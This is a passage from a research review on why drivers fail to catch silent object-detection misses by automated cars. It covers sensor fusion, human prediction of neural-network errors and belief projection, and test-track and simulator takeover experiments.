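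Lidar and radar also have weaknesses. Fog, spray and heavy rain scatter lidar's pulses, and dark surfaces reflect little of the light. Conventional radar gives only a coarse outline, so it can be hard to tell a stopped car from a sign or a bridge. Both sensors share fewer failures with a driver than a camera does, particularly at night. Adding them is therefore most useful where a supervising driver is least able to catch what the camera misses.

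Buerkle and colleagues checked how often lidar measured the objects in a public driving dataset. More than 99.8% of the relevant objects had more than two lidar points on them, and the few with none were completely hidden. The sensor therefore nearly always received a signal from the object, but the software still had to separate those points from the road surface.

Lazar and colleagues' system, which combines camera, lidar and tracking, missed 0.49% of traffic signs across 221,068 recorded sequences from more than 60 countries. Signs are unusually easy for lidar to detect because their reflective coating returns a much stronger signal than a pedestrian in a dark coat does. The system also had several chances to find each sign, so its miss rate is not comparable with the single-image rates above.

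### The argument for cameras alone

In 2021 Tesla began removing forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y cars and relying on cameras, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the website Electrek. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), an AI-generated article by 试驾备忘录, summarises the argument of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that conflicting sensors confuse the system and that this ambiguity is riskier than depending on one type of sensor.

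Combining sensors can cause errors. Lazar and colleagues first tried a detector that needed lidar points and camera images to line up closely. Calibration errors of less than a degree, or timing differences of milliseconds, were enough to separate a sign's lidar points from its image, and the detector's precision fell substantially. They then switched to a detector that tolerates small misalignments better because it works mainly from the camera image, though it still uses lidar as additional evidence.

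Disagreement between sensors can also reveal a missed object. When a car has only cameras and they miss something, it may have no sign of the error. If lidar detects something solid where the cameras detect nothing, the car has a reason to slow down or alert the driver.

The car can rely on different sensors at different times. If two sensors make independent errors, it can multiply the likelihood ratios of their evidence. Suppose lidar reports an obstacle, with a hit rate of 99.8% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the limits that Buerkle and colleagues give for their monitor, while the camera finds nothing. The lidar report has a likelihood ratio of about 50. If the camera misses 5% of obstacles by day and rarely raises a false alarm, its result has a ratio of about 0.05. The combined ratio is about 2.5, below the braking threshold of 10 in the theory section's example, so the car should not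 brake.

If the same camera misses 36% of obstacles at night, its failure to detect one is much weaker evidence that the road is clear. The camera's ratio rises to about 0.36 and the combined ratio to 18, so the car should brake. These numbers come from different systems and are only illustrative. The method also requires an estimate of the camera's current reliability, which may be difficult to get in fog.

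According to 快科技, Musk wrote in private messages that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available at the time. High-resolution radar has since become common. The US road safety regulator is now investigating nine crashes in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was in use in glare, fog or dust. These crashes don't show that radar would have helped, because that would require testing the same car with and without radar in those conditions.

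## Experiments on foreseeing the machine's mistakes

A driver's only warning of a silent miss is their own expectation that the car will fail. In the motorway example, a driver who expected trouble and had slowed from 30 to 25 metres per second would have 3.9 seconds to start braking for the van, instead of 2.5. Even without slowing down, a driver who expects a failure can move a foot to the brake and watch the van, instead of waiting to see what the car does.

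Garcia and colleagues argue that drivers need to predict failures to take over in time. This is difficult because a van the network is about to miss looks the same to the driver as one it has detected. Most experiments on foreseeing failures have shown people still pictures and asked them to predict a network's answer.

### Guessing the network's label

The most hopeful early results came from Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments with images that other researchers had made to fool networks. In all but one experiment, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to these images and asked them to guess the answers.

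The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, had labelled as familiar objects. One was a round golden blob that it labelled a bagel. Participants chose between the network's label and a label taken at random from the other 47 patterns, and they picked the network's label 74% of the time. A second group chose between the network's top two labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for the golden blob, and most of them also picked the network's first choice more often than chance.

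Later experiments used images that resembled television static, handwritten digits with some pixels altered, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading surfaces. In every experiment, at least 81% of participants matched the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify images.

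However, that percentage is the share of people who counted as agreeing with the network, not the share of guesses that matched. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average, so anyone with two or more matches counted, as did half of the people with exactly one. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. They also used the original data to work out how many images the average participant had matched.

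| Images and choices | People who beat chance | Images the average person matched | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Television static, 8 images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
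| Altered digits, 9 other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with noise in a corner, 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading surfaces, 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Both columns are correct, and both sides accept that people do better than chance at predicting the machine's mistakes. They disagree about how much better and why. Zhou and Firestone think people and networks pick up some of the same features in an image. Dujmović and colleagues think participants used crude cues, such as colour, to rule out labels that obviously did not fit.

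To test this, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and changed the alternatives. The network had labelled one pattern, which contained a bright orange curve, as a volcano. Some participants chose between "volcano" and three random labels, while others chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could contain an orange curve. Participants matched the network on 49.8% of the patterns with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones. Guessing would give 25%. The network's confidence in its label was above 99% with all 1,000 possible labels available.

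The choice of image mattered just as much. When the researchers replaced the patterns with others that the network labelled equally confidently but that people had picked as the poorest likenesses, agreement fell below chance. They also generated new static-like images, and people did no better than guessing on these.

Zhou and Firestone expected people to fail on some images, especially those with tiny changes to every pixel. They argued that such images matter less in practice, because a small rotation or change of size often restores the network's correct answer. They also pointed out that the real world can limit the possible answers. For example, if a driver sees odd marks on a speed limit sign, the car could misread it as only a few other numbers. But in the closest test to this, which used altered digits, the average participant matched the network's answer 16% of the time, compared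 with 11% for guessing.

### Predicting whether the network will fail

In all these experiments the network's answer was strange, so participants never had to decide whether it would make a mistake. Nartker, Zhou and Firestone asked people to make that prediction in *When will AI misclassify?* (2023). They used natural adversarial images, unaltered photographs of the kind that Hendrycks and colleagues collected because networks misclassify them. For example, a network might mistake a bird casting a shadow for a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella for a broom.

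In the first of five experiments, participants accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. In the next three, they also predicted what the wrong answer would be. The first four experiments offered two alternatives at a time. In the fifth, the photographs appeared in a continuous stream, which is more like watching a road, and participants could still anticipate the errors.

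This is the best evidence that people can foresee some of machine vision's mistakes. The researchers suggest that people can sense how easy or hard a photograph is to classify. That should help a driver anticipate a mistake about a strange shape in the lane, but not about a van that looks ordinary. Natural adversarial images are also an extreme group, because they fool many kinds of networks. The things a car's detector ordinarily misses may look much less unusual.

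### Belief projection

When people find an image easy, they tend to assume that it is easy for the network too. This assumption that the machine sees what they see is called belief projection. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) measured it in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, using a task in which the correct label was always available.

Participants were told that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. Each of 150 photographs came with two labels, and participants chose the one they thought the robot had picked. The robot was a version of the neural network ResNet-50. When it had misclassified a photograph, the options were the correct label and the network's wrong one. One photograph showed a barn that the network had labelled a flagpole, so a participant who expected the network to be right would choose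 "barn" and lose the point. Participants did not find out during the experiment whether their predictions were right.

The researchers chose 100 photographs that the network had got wrong and only 50 that it had got right, so that they would have plenty of errors to study. As a result, someone who recognised every photograph and assumed that the network did too would be right about the network only a third of the time.

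One group received no explanations. Another saw four example photographs, two from each category, chosen to lead a model of the learner to the network's answer. This group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contributed most to the network's answer. To make a map, the researchers covered different parts of the picture 1,000 times and recorded each time how likely the network was to give its label. In the barn photograph, the map showed that the network had given more weight to the weathervane than to the building.

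| Participants | Predicted the network's correct answers | Predicted the network's errors |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations (76 people) | 85% | 33% |
| Examples and saliency maps (66 people) | 79% | 44% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Complete belief projection with perfect recognition | 100% | 0% |

Even with explanations, people predicted fewer than half of the errors, so guessing at random would have caught more of them. Some of the errors they predicted probably involved no foresight. Someone who cannot tell a silky terrier from a Yorkshire terrier may choose the wrong breed, and if the network made the same mistake, this counts as a successful prediction. Consistent with this, people predicted the network's correct answers better and its errors worse when the categories were more familiar. Drivers are very familiar with vans and pedestrians, so belief projection may be particularly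 strong on the road.

Explanations mainly made people more willing to predict an error. People who saw them predicted errors more often than people who didn't, both when the network was wrong (44% against 33%) and when it was right (21% against 15%). In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well an observer tells two cases apart, with 0 meaning no ability. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was only very slightly higher with explanations (about 0.65) than without them (about 0.60). Individual participants differed widely, especially among those who saw the explanations.

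Explanations raised people's overall accuracy from 50% to 55%, but only because the network was wrong so often in the experiment. With a network that was wrong less than about 36% of the time, the same prediction rates would mean that explanations lowered overall accuracy. That may not matter to a driver, who loses little by watching closely when the car turns out to be right. Explanations that only make drivers more suspicious could therefore still be useful, provided the drivers don't tire of watching.

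In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021), Folke, Li and colleagues repeated the task with 160 people and 89 pictures. About a third were photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, a third were ordinary photographs that it had misclassified, and a third were natural adversarial images. The table gives the chance that a typical participant would predict the network's answer, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

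| Explanation | Ordinary photograph, network right | Ordinary photograph, network wrong | Natural adversarial image, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
| Saliency maps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Both | 88% | 39% | 47% |

Saliency maps helped more than examples, and adding examples to the maps didn't help further. The maps were particularly useful for adversarial images, presumably because they showed that the network relied on strange features. Even the best result for predicting the network's errors was only about as accurate as a coin toss.

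The participants of Nartker and colleagues could predict errors on the same kind of photograph, and people probably did worse here because they were asked a different question. People asked which photographs a machine will misclassify pay attention to anything unusual in them. Folke and colleagues asked what the network would answer, with the correct label as one option, and people chose the label that looked right to them. Zhou and Firestone's participants could not project their own answer onto the machine, because they were never offered a correct label. The abstract patterns had none, and in the test with altered digits the original digit was not among the choices.

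Other work also casts doubt on saliency maps. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people correctly predicted 46.9% of the cases in which a network reported an object that was not there and 36.7% of those in which it failed to recognise one that was, both worse than chance. Maps of earlier failures to recognise an object were of negligible use as examples. That is a serious limitation for a driver who must foresee when the car will miss something. A map can highlight what led the network to an answer, but it may show little when the network has overlooked an object.

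Saliency maps can also mislead people. In a 2018 study by Stock and Cisse, the maps made people more likely to agree with a network's wrong labels for adversarial images, according to *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments on saliency maps.

### Expectations about road signs

The photographs in these experiments were not specific to driving. In *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, Garcia, Mishler and colleagues asked drivers about a stop sign altered to fool a network, and found that the drivers overestimated the AI's ability to recognise it. In 2025, Garcia and colleagues extended this to 11 types of sign, including stop, yield, speed limit and school zone signs.

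The researchers excluded 64 of their 230 participants for having no driving licence, failing attention checks or appearing to have completed the survey with automated tools. The remaining 166 saw each sign in four versions: intact, with almost invisible changes, with visible changes, and with its pixels scrambled. For each image, they rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that they recognised the sign and that "current AI technology" would.

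| Version of the sign | Average rating, self and AI combined |
|---|---|
| Intact | 6.16 |
| Almost invisible changes | 6.16 |
| Visible changes | 6.15 |
| Scrambled pixels | 2.54 |

These averages combine people's ratings of themselves and of the AI, so they don't directly show how well people expected the AI to perform. But across all images, participants rated themselves at 5.33 and the AI at 5.18, and this gap did not vary significantly between versions. So their ratings of the AI on altered signs were probably close to 6 too. The researchers had predicted that visible changes would make people doubt the AI more, but the changes did not have this effect.

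Belief projection would produce this pattern. Participants expected the AI to read the altered signs, which they could read themselves, and to fail on the scrambled signs, which they could not.

It is less certain that they were too optimistic about real cars. The researchers generated the altered signs with published methods for fooling networks, and did not test any car's system on them. They also left "current AI technology" undefined, to avoid influencing the answers. A car's camera captures a sign repeatedly as the car approaches, and the car may also have a map with the speed limit, so it might correctly identify an altered sign that fools a network in a single image. The results are stronger evidence that people disregard such changes when they judge a machine than that they overestimate any particular car.

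Participants also gave higher ratings to signs they considered more important for safety. They may have assumed that an AI pays more attention to a stop sign than to a roundabout sign, although the networks process both in the same way. But they rated their own ability higher for those signs too, so the signs may just have been more familiar to them.

### Judging a train's person detector

Danger also affects how people judge a machine when they can see exactly what it has missed. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) reports three experiments with 33 people each. Participants saw sequences of ten images with people on or near railway tracks. Red ellipses marked the people an AI had supposedly detected, though Müller had placed them by hand to control the errors. Participants then rated the AI's work from 0 to 100.

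An instruction video explained that the AI only had to detect people and could not judge whether they were in danger. Yet the AI's score depended on where the missed person stood, which it would not have done if participants had followed the video strictly. In the first experiment, for people who were relatively hard to see, the AI scored 36 on average when it missed someone on the track close to the train, and 82 when the person was far away and clear of the track. The other two experiments produced similar gaps, of 38 against 80 and 45 against 85.

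The person's visibility made a smaller difference. The average rating was 95 when the AI detected everyone, 66 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 54 when it missed people in plain sight. Participants may have been more forgiving when they could hardly see the person themselves, which would be another form of belief projection. But people who were hard to see were often far from the train, where a miss was less urgent, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

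A missed person in a distant field may be as useful for predicting a detector's next miss as a missed person on the track, though it is reasonable to worry more about the one on the track. If a detector fails to register a clearly visible person beside the road, it may also fail to register a similar person in the lane. A driver who excuses the first miss because it did no harm ignores one of the few clues available about the detector.

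Müller's participants had an easier task than a driver in one important way. The missing ellipse showed them each error, so they judged mistakes that had already happened and did not have to predict any. Müller also notes that experts might have judged differently from these laypeople.

### Expecting an error without a prompt

Guessing a network's wrong label is a different skill from expecting it to fail. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) used a task closer to a driver's, in which people saw a labelled image and predicted whether a classifier would label it correctly. But even this task prompted people to consider a possible error with every image. A driver has to think, unprompted, about whether the car has detected the van ahead, while the van is plainly visible and the car is driving normally.

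The driver also needs to know whether the car will brake for the van, rather than what the network would call it. When the network misses the van, there may be no wrong label to guess and nothing in the van's appearance to suggest one, so being able to match a golden blob with the label "bagel" is of little use. Recognising that a scene is difficult, as in Nartker and colleagues' first experiment, is more relevant.

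Knowing when detectors tend to fail may be more useful than predicting individual mistakes. A driver who knows that detectors miss more people at night can watch more closely after dark. People may learn some of these patterns from experience. Participants in Zhou and Firestone's test with television static improved over eight trials, and Folke and colleagues suggest that adversarial images with explanations could teach users how a network goes wrong. Other networks may learn these patterns more easily than people do. Han and Zhang, in *Unveiling AI’s Blind Spots*, trained networks to predict another network's errors, and the best did so for familiar, unfamiliar and adversarial images.

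Errors are also far rarer on the road than in these experiments. Suppose a car's network is wrong about 100 of 10,000 objects, and a driver predicts its errors at the same rates as Yang and colleagues' participants did without explanations. The driver would foresee about 33 of the 100 errors but also expect about 1,460 errors that never happened, so only about 2% of the expected errors would be real. With explanations, the driver would foresee 44 errors and expect about 2,090 that never happened, so the share would still be about 2%. Real drivers are unlikely to stay so suspicious. Song and Wolfe found that people became less ready to report hazards when hazards were rare, and a driver who keeps expecting failures that never come may likewise stop expecting them.

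## Simulator and test-track experiments on catching the machine's mistakes

A driver who has not foreseen a silent miss can still prevent a crash after the obstacle comes into view, but has to see it, realise that the car will not respond, choose between braking and steering, and act. For the van on the motorway, the driver has two and a half seconds to do all of this.

### Seeing early, acting late

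Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, measured when drivers looked at a hazard and when they reacted to it. In a simulator, 48 people wearing eye-tracking glasses travelled along town streets at 30 mph (48 km/h), sometimes driving by hand and sometimes supervising a Level 2 system with their hands off the wheel. The system never reacted to hazards, and the researchers had told the drivers this. The table shows when drivers first braked or steered, relative to the moment the hazard developed.

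| Hazard | Driving by hand | Level 2 | Extra delay with Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian crossing from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across the lane | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

People first looked at these hazards about equally early whether they were driving by hand or supervising, so most of the delay arose after they had seen them. They often slowed down as a precaution when driving by hand, but when supervising they tended to wait and were less likely to react to a pedestrian who walked up to the kerb and then stopped.

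A mistaken belief that the car would brake can't easily explain this, because participants knew it wouldn't. Lee and colleagues suggest that steering by hand keeps a driver's eyes and limbs working together, and that automation disrupts this coordination. The drivers also had to move their hands back to the wheel to steer.

If an alert driver on a motorway needs 1.5 seconds to respond to the van when driving by hand, an extra second uses up all the time available. Drivers may not notice that they have become slower. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment at Macquarie University in which people using automation recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand, but overestimated how ready they were to respond.

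### Announced failures and silent ones

Most published takeover times come from experiments in which the car prompts the driver to take over. In *Highly automated driving*, for example, a simulated Level 3 car showed an alert and played a sound when it could not handle a situation, and the driver had eight seconds to take control. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) and *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) both note that research has concentrated on such takeover requests.

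Drivers who receive a takeover request don't have to realise for themselves that the car will not cope, so their response times show how quickly people can return to driving once they know they have to. When the car misses an object and gives no warning, drivers must also work out for themselves that they need to take over.

*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) compares supervised and unsupervised automation on a test track. Some drivers crashed into an obstacle that a supervised system did not respond to. When a system that needed no supervision issued a takeover request before the same event, nobody crashed. The second group also had not been responsible for watching the road, so the request was not the only difference. Still, the result suggests that people can avoid this obstacle if they know in time that they are driving. An early request is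 better, because drivers looked at the road less than in ordinary driving for up to 15 seconds after it.

Several experiments on silent failures involve faulty steering instead of a missed object. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) compared how drivers responded with their hands on or off the wheel when the car drifted out of its lane. Drivers with their hands on first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off. Mole, Pekkanen and Sheppard (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, found that response times to steering failures depended on how severe the failure was and how much else the driver had to think about.

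These times don't apply to the van. A driver holding the wheel may feel the car's motion change when it drifts, but a car that has failed to detect a van can continue smoothly in the middle of its lane.

### The obstacle that the car ignored

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, in conditions much closer to the motorway example. In two of these, which Pipkorn and colleagues later analysed in more detail, 76 people supervised a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, which worked reliably throughout.

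The researchers had told participants to supervise constantly and intervene when necessary, and had explained that the system had limitations, for example with objects in the lane. Sixty of the participants had received classroom training. During the drive, anyone who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder to watch the road.

After half an hour, the car in front suddenly left the lane, revealing either a stationary dummy car or a rubbish bag about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. Participants could have seen the obstacle briefly earlier, from a crest about 11 seconds away, before the car in front hid it again. Their own car neither braked nor warned them.

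Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle with their eyes on it. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for this rate is wide, from about 19% to 39%. Drivers hit the dummy car (8 of 30) about as often as the rubbish bag (13 of 46), so the crashes probably can't be explained by drivers thinking the bag was harmless. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Of the 30 drivers who had to do so, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46.

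Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers' mistaken expectation that the automation would act. When asked afterwards, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected this, although the researchers had told them otherwise. About 77% said they had not realised, or had realised too late, that they needed to act. Belief projection would produce this expectation, since a driver who can plainly see an obstacle may assume that the car can too.

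Pipkorn and colleagues used video to time the reactions of 46 drivers who reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle the obstacle and 26 who reported low trust. Both groups first showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the typical low-trust driver started steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. The 0.8-second difference is a rough estimate of the time lost by waiting for the car to act.

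A driver braking at 6 m/s² from 70 km/h has to start at least 1.6 seconds before the car would otherwise reach an obstacle to stop short of it. The typical high-trust driver therefore acted when only steering could prevent a collision. None of the drivers who crashed had braked, about half had started to steer, and a third had never put their hands on the wheel.

An object appears to grow faster as it gets closer, and Pipkorn and colleagues think drivers use this growth to decide when to act. Someone who expects the car to brake will tolerate more growth before stepping in. They describe an earlier simulator experiment in which adaptive cruise control, which normally slows for the car in front, failed to do so without warning. Its users braked later than people using ordinary cruise control, which never slows for traffic.

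All 21 drivers who crashed reported high trust, but so did 25 who avoided the obstacle. The drivers rated their trust after the event, so crashing may have influenced their answers. Kamaraj (2023) used objective measures of trust with 24 drivers and also found that those with high trust were less likely to respond to an automation error.

The formula for uncaught misses in the theory section assumes that drivers catch a miss if they can see the obstacle, are watching and have time. Most of the drivers who crashed on the test track seem to have met these conditions, so the formula also needs to include the chance that a driver realises they must act. If this chance is 72%, the share of test-track drivers who avoided the obstacle, uncaught misses rise from 0.10% to about 0.63% for a machine that misses 2% of obstacles and an always watchful driver who independently misses 5%. The true chance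 will vary with the situation, but 72% is well below the 90% catch rate behind the highest braking threshold considered earlier.

### Newer tests of silent misses

Two simulator experiments from 2026 tested whether drivers catch silent misses in towns. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people complete five 25-minute drives over 9 to 13 days. For 22 of them, the driving system worked perfectly until the last drive. The other 23 received five takeover requests in every drive, each four seconds before the system switched off. In the last drive, the car did not respond to a 10 km/h sign or to a construction barrier 50 metres beyond it.

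| Experiment | Experience before the failure | What the car ignored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues | 30 minutes of reliable automation | Dummy car or rubbish bag | 21 of 76 drivers crashed |
| Nkusi and colleagues, no requests | About two hours over five drives | Construction barrier | 2 of 22 drivers crashed |
| Nkusi and colleagues, with requests | The same, with five requests per drive | Construction barrier | 1 of 23 drivers crashed |
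| Wang and colleagues | A practice failure, then six more in one drive | Pedestrians, vehicles and roadworks | No takeover in 32 of 218 events |

Nkusi and colleagues recorded too few crashes to compare the groups, but the near misses are more informative. In the group without requests, 8 of 22 drivers crashed or came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, compared with 4 of 23 in the other group. Drivers who had received requests also reacted significantly sooner. Drivers can apparently learn from requests that the car has limits, even if they have never experienced a silent miss.

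The crash rate was lower than on the Swedish track, probably because the task was easier. At 30 km/h, drivers had nearly six seconds between the sign and the barrier. Nkusi and colleagues also suspect that participants expected something unusual in the final session. There were still three crashes, even though the car monitored the drivers' gaze and warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds at a time.

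Wang and colleagues gave 48 drivers six silent failures each. Drivers failed to take over in about 15% of the recorded events. When they did take over, they did so an average of 1.1 seconds before the car would have crashed. The researchers counted a takeover as successful if the driver braked or steered at any point before impact. But at 50 km/h, a driver braking at 6 m/s² has to start about 1.2 seconds before the collision to stop in time. Many of the successful takeovers might therefore have ended in a crash unless the driver could steer around the hazard.

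These drivers were also better prepared than most. They had practised a silent failure beforehand, and three-quarters of them had a display that showed what the car had detected, where it planned to go, or both.

Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds later for hazards hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Detectors also miss more people in the dark, so the car would make more mistakes when drivers have less time to correct them. However, Lee and colleagues found no effect of darkness on when drivers reacted, although drivers took longer to look at a pedestrian approaching from the left (2.3 seconds, against 1.9 by day).

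### Why drivers watch less well over time

People generally get worse at spotting occasional events the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Greenlee and others in which drivers watched for hazards for 40 minutes and pressed a button whenever they detected one. Overall, people supervising a Level 2 system did about as well as people driving by hand, but their performance declined more steeply during the drive. They raised more false alarms and became worse at telling dangerous events from harmless ones.

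In Lee and colleagues' own experiment, supervising drivers looked at hazards as early as people driving by hand, perhaps partly because the drives lasted only nine minutes. On the Swedish track, lapses of attention appeared within half an hour. Just before the obstacle first came into view, the drivers who later crashed were looking at the road about 70% of the time, compared with 86% for the others.

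In Nkusi and colleagues' group that received no takeover requests, trust was significantly higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. It tended to rise a little during each drive and fall slightly in the days between. Across all the drives, trust averaged 3.54 on a five-point scale in this group and 3.21 in the group that received requests.

Higher trust did not increase the share of time drivers spent looking away from the road, which stayed at around 20%, perhaps because of the gaze warnings. But individual glances away tended to get longer, especially in the group without requests, though the researchers did not test this trend statistically. A long glance is more dangerous than several short ones that add up to the same time, because an obstacle can appear and come close before the driver looks up.

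It is reasonable for a driver's trust to grow after trips without a failure. A driver who starts with no idea how likely a failure is can estimate the chance of one on the next trip as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of trips so far without a failure. The estimate is 1 in 12 after 10 trips and about 1 in 500 after 500. The driver may be right that a failure is unlikely on any one trip, but supervision is meant to catch the failure when it does happen.

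People also miss more hazards when hazards are rare, even when they are looking for them. In the dashcam experiments that Song and Wolfe reanalysed, the miss rate more than doubled when hazards were rare, and it rose further when only 1% of clips contained one. The miss rate stayed high when participants could correct their answers, so hasty responses don't explain it. Briefing participants beforehand didn't remove the effect either.

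A break may restore vigilance, and a frightening failure may reduce trust. Neither makes dangerous misses more common, so the effect of their rarity would remain, and it may get stronger as cars improve.

### How the type of error affects the driver

A car that makes mistakes more often might keep its driver more alert, but this depends on the kind of mistake. In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?*, 48 people drove through a simulated suburb with automatic emergency braking that missed obstacles, worked perfectly or gave false alarms, and then faced a potentially fatal failure. The drivers with less sensitive braking were more vigilant and handled this failure better. More automation led to significantly worse performance with every kind of braking system. The same research group had already compared these three kinds of braking in 2019.

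This doesn't mean that a carmaker should let a car miss more obstacles. Suppose a car misses 1% of obstacles and its drivers catch half of those, leaving 0.5% uncaught. If a less sensitive version misses 2%, its drivers must catch more than three-quarters of those for the change to improve safety. Drivers in the experiment did become more vigilant, but an increase from half to more than three-quarters would be a lot to expect.

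*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2007 experiment by Dixon and others in which people performed worse with an automated aid prone to false alarms than with one prone to misses. They had to follow a moving target while the aid helped them monitor a system for faults. With the aid prone to false alarms, they had to check every alert, which slowed them down, and they made more errors even when the alert was correct. They relied less on the aid that missed faults and watched the raw data themselves.

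Researchers often separate compliance, which is acting when a machine raises an alarm, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it stays silent. According to Matzen and colleagues, false alarms and misses each reduce both compliance and reliance, but false alarms reduce compliance more. Compliance matters most for a collision warning or a takeover request. When a machine misses something silently, the danger is that the driver relies on it too much. Both the braking experiment and Dixon's show that people monitor more closely when they know that a machine misses things.

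Matzen and colleagues' experiments show that people often fail to find what a machine has missed. The researchers, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, asked people online to search cloudy images for a perfect T among similar shapes with an off-centre crossbar. In most of the experiments, a simulated machine drew a box around anything it classified as a T. Participants knew that the machine could be wrong.

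People working without the machine found about 74% of the Ts. In a second experiment, 208 people worked with a machine that was right on between 50% and 95% of images. When the machine missed a T, they found it less than 70% of the time on average, whatever the machine's overall accuracy. They did slightly worse than people without any help, even though the researchers had recruited more reliable online workers this time.

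False alarms were much easier to catch than misses, because the box showed people where to look. Participants rejected nearly all false alarms when the machine was often wrong, but significantly fewer when it was right 95% of the time. In a third experiment, 587 people again caught false alarms more often than misses. The machine's accuracy had no significant effect, though the trend was in the same direction. The evidence that people overlook misses more often than false alarms is therefore stronger than the evidence that they overlook a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

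People who trusted the machine too much also missed more of its mistakes in the search. Among those who worked with the least accurate machine, which was right half the time, people who overestimated its accuracy gave the correct answer on 67% of the images it got wrong, compared with 85% for people who estimated its accuracy correctly.

People learned different things about the machine in the two tasks. Matzen and colleagues gave no feedback, so participants who overlooked a T never learned that the machine had missed it too. In the braking experiment, a miss left the driver facing an obstacle in the road. Ordinary driving is probably closer to the letter search most of the time, because most misses involve objects that would never have required hard braking. Drivers therefore rarely get the experience that made people more vigilant in the braking experiment.

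Another difference is that Dixon's participants had a second task, so they lost time checking each false alarm. A supervising driver doesn't have to search for the cause of unwanted braking in the same way.

An unexplained false alarm may only slightly change how much people watch the road. DEKRA (2024), a German vehicle-testing company, simulated a Level 3 car that issued a takeover request either with no apparent cause or with a clear reason. DEKRA reports that both kinds of request made people spend more time watching traffic, by about ten percent on average, with no major difference between them. The participants were reading or answering emails, as Level 3 allows, so the result may not hold for drivers who are already supposed to be watching the road.

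### What simulators and test tracks leave out

Simulator experiments could make automation look more harmful than it is. Pipkorn notes that people may take more risks in a simulator because they know the danger isn't real, and that a simulator may not reproduce the motion and visual cues that help a driver judge whether an object is stationary. Researchers also use simulators for the most critical situations, because testing these on a road would be unethical.

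The concern has some support. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note in *Automation Aftereffects* that simulator studies have found worse driving and delayed responses after people take back control, but that nobody knew how far this applied to real cars. For her thesis, Pipkorn tested unsupervised automation on a test track and public roads and could not confirm the severe effects seen in simulators. But her tests used takeover requests, so they don't show that simulators exaggerate the danger of silent misses. The 28% crash rate came from a real car on a test track, although the obstacles were soft and there was no other traffic.

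Experiments are also too short to show what happens after months of use. Nkusi and colleagues' participants spent about two hours with the automation. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, observed 29 people over four weeks of driving with Volvo's Pilot Assist. In two of the three groups, drivers were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group showed high levels of both behaviors. If attention keeps declining after the first month, even the longest of these experiments would overestimate how well drivers supervise.

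Finally, failures are far more frequent in experiments than in real driving, which keeps people alert. Lee and colleagues' participants met a hazard or possible hazard about once a minute, and Wang and colleagues' participants experienced six silent failures in a single drive. Victor and colleagues avoided this by using only one obstacle per person, but it still came after just half an hour.

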